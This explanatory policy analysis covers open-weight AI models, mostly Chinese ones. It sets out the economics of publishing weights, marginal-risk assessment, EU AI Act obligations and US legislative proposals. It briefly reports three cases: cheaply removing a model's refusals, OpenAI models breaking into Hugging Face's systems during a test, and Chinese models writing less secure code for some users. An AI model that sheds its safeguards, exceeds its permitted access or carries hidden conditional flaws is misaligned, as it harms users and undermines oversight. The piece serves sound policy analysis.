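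The "less than half" figure is fragile. To calculate the exposure cost, Jamison and Yu assumed that each extra user was worth 2.5 units in the short run, but the next step of their method gave 0.03. Repeating the steps until the two numbers agreed was numerically unstable. Their model also has only two kinds of reward, so a state subsidy could be counted as long-run commercial value. The model doesn't cover Moonshot or Z.ai.

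Still, the general finding is plausible. If companies publish weights mainly for future benefits, they may stop once they have enough users or their models are good enough to sell. A government that wants open models cannot assume companies will keep supplying them.

### The case for openness

The debate in Washington is mostly about Chinese models. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) describes two camps. One wants to restrict the models or ban them from American infrastructure, citing security risks and stolen intellectual property. The other, led by software engineers and technologists who use the models, warns about the downsides of restrictions and denies that anything was stolen.

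Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, belongs to the second camp. He said in July 2026 that American companies should "absolutely" use Chinese models that are cheaper than American ones. Nvidia sells chips to the companies that run these models. The investor Bill Gurley argued in the *Washington Post* that requiring licenses for open models because they are considered dangerous would contradict the free-market principles behind American innovation.

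Their economic argument, set out in Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026), is that any company with servers can sell access to a published model, and this competition pushes the price towards the cost of computing. The House committees reply that the competition is unfair because Chinese developers can sustain heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing.

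Low prices may also be temporary. Mozilla reports that DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 in August 2026, the first increase by an open developer that Mozilla had recorded. But customers of an open model can move to another host or run the published version themselves, whereas customers of a closed model have to pay the new price or change models.

Mozilla also values the independence that open models give people whom large companies have little reason to serve. A broadcaster in New Zealand has built speech models for the Māori language under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that provided them. Farmers in East Africa diagnose cassava diseases with a model that runs offline on a phone. These examples are good reasons to protect small and specialised models, but they don't show that developers should publish the most capable ones.

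Research provides a broader argument for releasing weights, since many experiments cannot be done through an API. Much of this research would work as well on models that are a year or two old, though studies of the newest abilities would not.

The last argument is about power. If a few companies control the best models, they decide who may use them and for what, and a government can put pressure on all of them at once. Publishing the weights ends that control over anyone who can afford the hardware to run the model or find a host willing to run it. It also gives criminals and hostile states the same abilities, because a developer cannot publish weights only for people it trusts.

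### The case for limits

Supporters of limits worry most about misuse that nobody can reverse. According to Bot Mutiny, the House committees cite an estimate that it cost $4,400 to reduce the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest model from about 95% to between 3% and 6%.

The committees also describe a series of attacks on large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. These reports are evidence that criminals use open models in serious attacks, but they do not establish how much the model helped, and the attacker might have succeeded with a different one.

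The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), whose contributors include researchers at Cambridge and the Chinese companies Alibaba Cloud and MiniMax, gives a similar warning. It recommends testing for dangerous abilities before deployment when the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. It also recommends keeping the option to roll a system back or shut it down. A developer that publishes its weights gives up that option, so following this advice strictly would mean not publishing any model that poses such a risk.

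Keeping the weights private does not prevent every accident. Hansen (2026) recalls in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test in July 2026.

The House committees' other main concern is dependence on China. They compare open models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The committees think models could be harder to trace than equipment, because people adapt them, rename them and build them into other products.

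The comparison is weaker on how long replacement would take, since DoorDash expects to need six months at most. According to Bot Mutiny, Airbnb and DoorDash had paid nothing to a Chinese developer. A downloaded copy also keeps working if the Chinese government cuts off access, so the two companies depend on China more for future models than for the ones they already have.

Running the model on American servers does not remove whatever its developer trained into it. The Manhattan Institute cites tests in which several Chinese models wrote less secure code for some users than for others. Users can test for known problems like this, but they may miss a flaw that appears only in circumstances they did not think to test.

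Finally, free models may reduce the returns to companies that pay for training. A sponsor of a bill on distillation attacks made a similar complaint about distillation, saying that staying ahead is "incredibly expensive" for American companies and that distillation rewards stealing over innovation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

Lost revenue is a reason to stop fraud, but a weak one for restricting publication, because a developer that publishes its own weights has accepted the loss. Its closed competitors may earn less, as they would with any cheaper rival. Lost revenue is a stronger argument against a law requiring companies to publish their weights.

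### What does one more model add?

Most of these harms are possible without the model in question, so a common test asks how much its publication would add. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out this approach in 2024 in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. In its simplest form:

marginal risk = expected harm with publication − expected harm without it

An analyst first describes a specific threat, such as criminals using a model to write fraudulent emails. The analyst then estimates how much of this happens with existing tools, how well existing defences work, and how much worse the published model would make it. Finally, the analyst considers whether defenders could adapt and states the assumptions behind these estimates.

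The test gives different results for different models. In OpenAI's own worst-case tests, gpt-oss added little. GLM-5.3 probably added much more hacking ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro probably added less than GLM-5.3, because open models with similar hacking skills were already available.

The answer also depends on who might misuse the model. A large state can train its own, and few amateurs can run a model with trillions of parameters. Publication may matter most to groups in between, such as criminal gangs with some money and technical skill. A hosting service with weak controls would also give access to people without that money or skill.

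Regulators who assess each release separately can underestimate the combined effect of several releases, even if their estimate for each model is accurate. Suppose a regulator allows each release to exceed the most dangerous available model by 5% on some measure of ability. After ten such releases, the best available model would be 63% more capable by that measure.

CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, therefore argues for judging Chinese systems by what they can do as well as by how far behind they are. This avoids the problem of small steps, but it could lead a government to block a model that adds nothing to what people can already download.

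Marginal risk is the better guide to whether stopping a particular release would reduce harm, and absolute risk to how much a country should spend on defence. A regulator could also catch small increases in risk that add up over successive releases by comparing each new model with a fixed baseline, such as the models available on a particular date.

### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act regulates "general-purpose" models, including large language models, but gives some open ones fewer duties. A developer normally has to prepare technical documents for regulators and for companies that build on the model. It can skip these documents if it publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets people use, change and redistribute the model freely. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

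The European Commission interpreted "free and open-source" narrowly in guidelines it issued in July 2025. A licence does not qualify if it limits use by companies above a certain size or requires a separate agreement for some commercial uses. The Kimi K3 licence and Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 would probably both fail for this reason.

Models with "systemic risk" lose the exemption whatever their licence. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, though the developer can try to rebut this. Developers of these models have to test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. They do not need official approval before releasing them.

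Kimi K2, at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is well below the threshold, but Kimi K3.1 Pro is close to it. K3.1 Pro has 104 billion active parameters, so pretraining it on as many tokens as Kimi K2 would take 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and pretraining it on 20 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10²⁵. Post-training compute also counts, so the model is probably above the threshold.

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies a model usually becomes its legal provider if the modification takes more than a third as much computation as the original training. If the company cannot find out the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10²³ FLOP for others.

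| Modification | Computation, relative to the original | Becomes the provider? |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter for Kimi K2 on 50 million tokens | 1/465,000 | No |
| Cursor's Composer 2 | About 3 times | Yes, if it sells the model in the EU |

A third of Kimi K2's pretraining would cost about $2.2 million at the prices used earlier. The new provider's duties cover only its own changes, such as documenting the data it added. A company may also have to act as the provider if it brings the model into the EU as part of its own product when the original developer has clearly excluded the EU.

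The one-third rule spares small businesses, but it is based on computation rather than danger, so someone could remove a model's refusals for a few thousand dollars without coming near the threshold.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models and order them to restrict or withdraw a model. Such an order would not affect private copies of the weights.

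### American policy

The US government has mostly supported open weights. In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, advised President Biden not to restrict the open models then available. The NTIA used the marginal-risk approach and found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government monitor new models and be ready to act.

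President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further and encouraged open models, partly because they could become global standards. It let developers decide whether to publish. It also promised start-ups and academics better access to computing power, and directed the government to study Chinese models for signs of Communist Party influence.

Kimi K3 tested this policy a year later. In July 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese developers that had built their models on "theft". A lobby group for smaller technology companies urged Trump not to ban Chinese open models, according to a report that Fedasiuk links to. Mozilla writes that Washington debated a ban and decided against it. In September, Bessent told Congress that more American open-source AI was the key to competing with China (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models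 to compete with China*).

Congress is considering several bills. Global Times' *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* (2026), a commentary in Chinese state media, reports that Congress advanced the Open-Source AI Leadership Act on 1 September. The bill would promote American open models and publicise the risks of models from foreign adversaries. Global Times sees the bill as a sign of American anxiety about China's progress.

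A Senate draft could restrict American developers too. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that negotiators want to give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. The draft would also override state AI laws.

The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act targets foreign companies that copy American models through an API. It would use export controls and sanctions to make this more expensive, according to *对抗性蒸馏”成新风险，美国拟立法打击AI“薅羊毛* (2026), from the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网. Existing laws are hard to use because the people responsible are abroad and it is difficult to prove that particular outputs improved a rival's model.

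The bill's progress is less clear. 虎嗅网 wrote on 10 July that the House had passed it. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report published on 29 July, mentions only that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it without objection. It had not become law by 15 November, when Hansen was still urging the government to pass it.

何 reports that the bill's critics have two main objections: it relies heavily on violations of terms of service, which differ between companies and can change at any time, and it would create a public list of offenders without requiring enough independent evidence. Critics want the bill to cover only deliberate account fraud combined with systematic copying, and to explicitly protect open-source development and safety research.

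Fedasiuk makes the same distinction. He argues that a ban on distillation would be unenforceable, because any legitimate customer can turn a model's answers into training data. He supports sanctions against companies that commit industrial-scale fraud, but expects the sanctions to slow Chinese progress rather than stop it.

### What the House committees recommend

The House committees published their investigation on 20 November 2026. Bot Mutiny reports their finding that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on the leading site for open models over the previous year, though downloads are only a rough measure of use. The best American open model ranked tenth in the latest independent ranking the committees reviewed, behind six Chinese models.

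The committees' 12 recommendations include a programme to build American open models and a systematic evaluation of Chinese ones. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) also lists a standard for recording where a model came from and an "AI bill of materials", an inventory of the AI components in a product. The committees would bar Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, with a narrow waiver, and from high-risk uses in critical infrastructure. They do not propose a general ban on private use.

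The chairmen also asked Trump to give American open-weight developers access to federal computing and to have government agencies use those developers' models. The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* adds that the administration is considering requiring companies to disclose their use of Chinese models. A disclosure rule would discourage use without a ban, which could anger industry or Beijing.

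These proposals would reduce dependence on China, but they don't address misuse. An American model with GLM-5.3's abilities would be just as useful to attackers and just as hard to withdraw. The Manhattan Institute's proposal addresses misuse more directly, by requiring each model to pass an independent risk evaluation before release. American companies want an antitrust exemption so that they can cooperate against security threats and distillation. In return, the institute would have them publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule.

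The leading companies might refuse such a deal, since they hold back even older models partly for fear of distillation. Companies that accepted would need a rule for models that failed the evaluation, or the schedule would pressure evaluators to approve them.

### China's support may have limits

The House committees quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who described combining "low-cost technology exports" with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". The committees read this as a plan to make other countries dependent. The quotation supports that reading, but the researchers may not speak for the companies, which also have ordinary commercial reasons to want loyal customers.

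Beijing's interest in openness could also change. According to the committees, it has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models. A country that publishes its best models gives its military and commercial rivals the same abilities, and this matters more as Chinese models approach the frontier.

### What still works after publication?

Governments have much less control once people have downloaded the weights.

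| Measure | Can it prevent publication? | Effect after publication |
|---|---|---|
| Power to block unsafe models | Yes, within the government's reach | Can stop official distribution, but not private copies |
| Required testing and risk reduction | Sometimes, if the developer decides not to publish | Can inform users and defenders |
| Chinese limits on overseas access | Yes, for future Chinese models | None on existing copies |
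| Sanctions on a developer | Only by deterring it | Can make customers and partners cautious |
| Bans in government and infrastructure | No | Remove the model from those systems |
| Disclosure and inventories | No | Show where a model is in use |
| Support for domestic open models | No | Gives users an alternative |

The record of sanctions against open-weight developers is limited. The Commerce Department's Entity List restricts exports of American technology to the companies on it. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) notes that by mid-October the United States had not added any Chinese open-weight developer to the list over distillation. Zhipu was already on the list for other reasons and still published GLM-5.3.

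Measures taken before publication make most sense for the few models with dangerous abilities that no downloadable model yet has. Extending them to every open model would burden research and small businesses for little gain in safety. A government can also enforce these measures only on developers within its jurisdiction. The US government could stop Amazon from publishing a dangerous model, but it would need the Chinese government's cooperation to stop Moonshot.

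That cooperation hardly exists yet. When the World Internet Conference assessed how well 24 countries were prepared to govern advanced AI, fewer than 30% had stable arrangements in the category that covers open-source models, data and supply chains.
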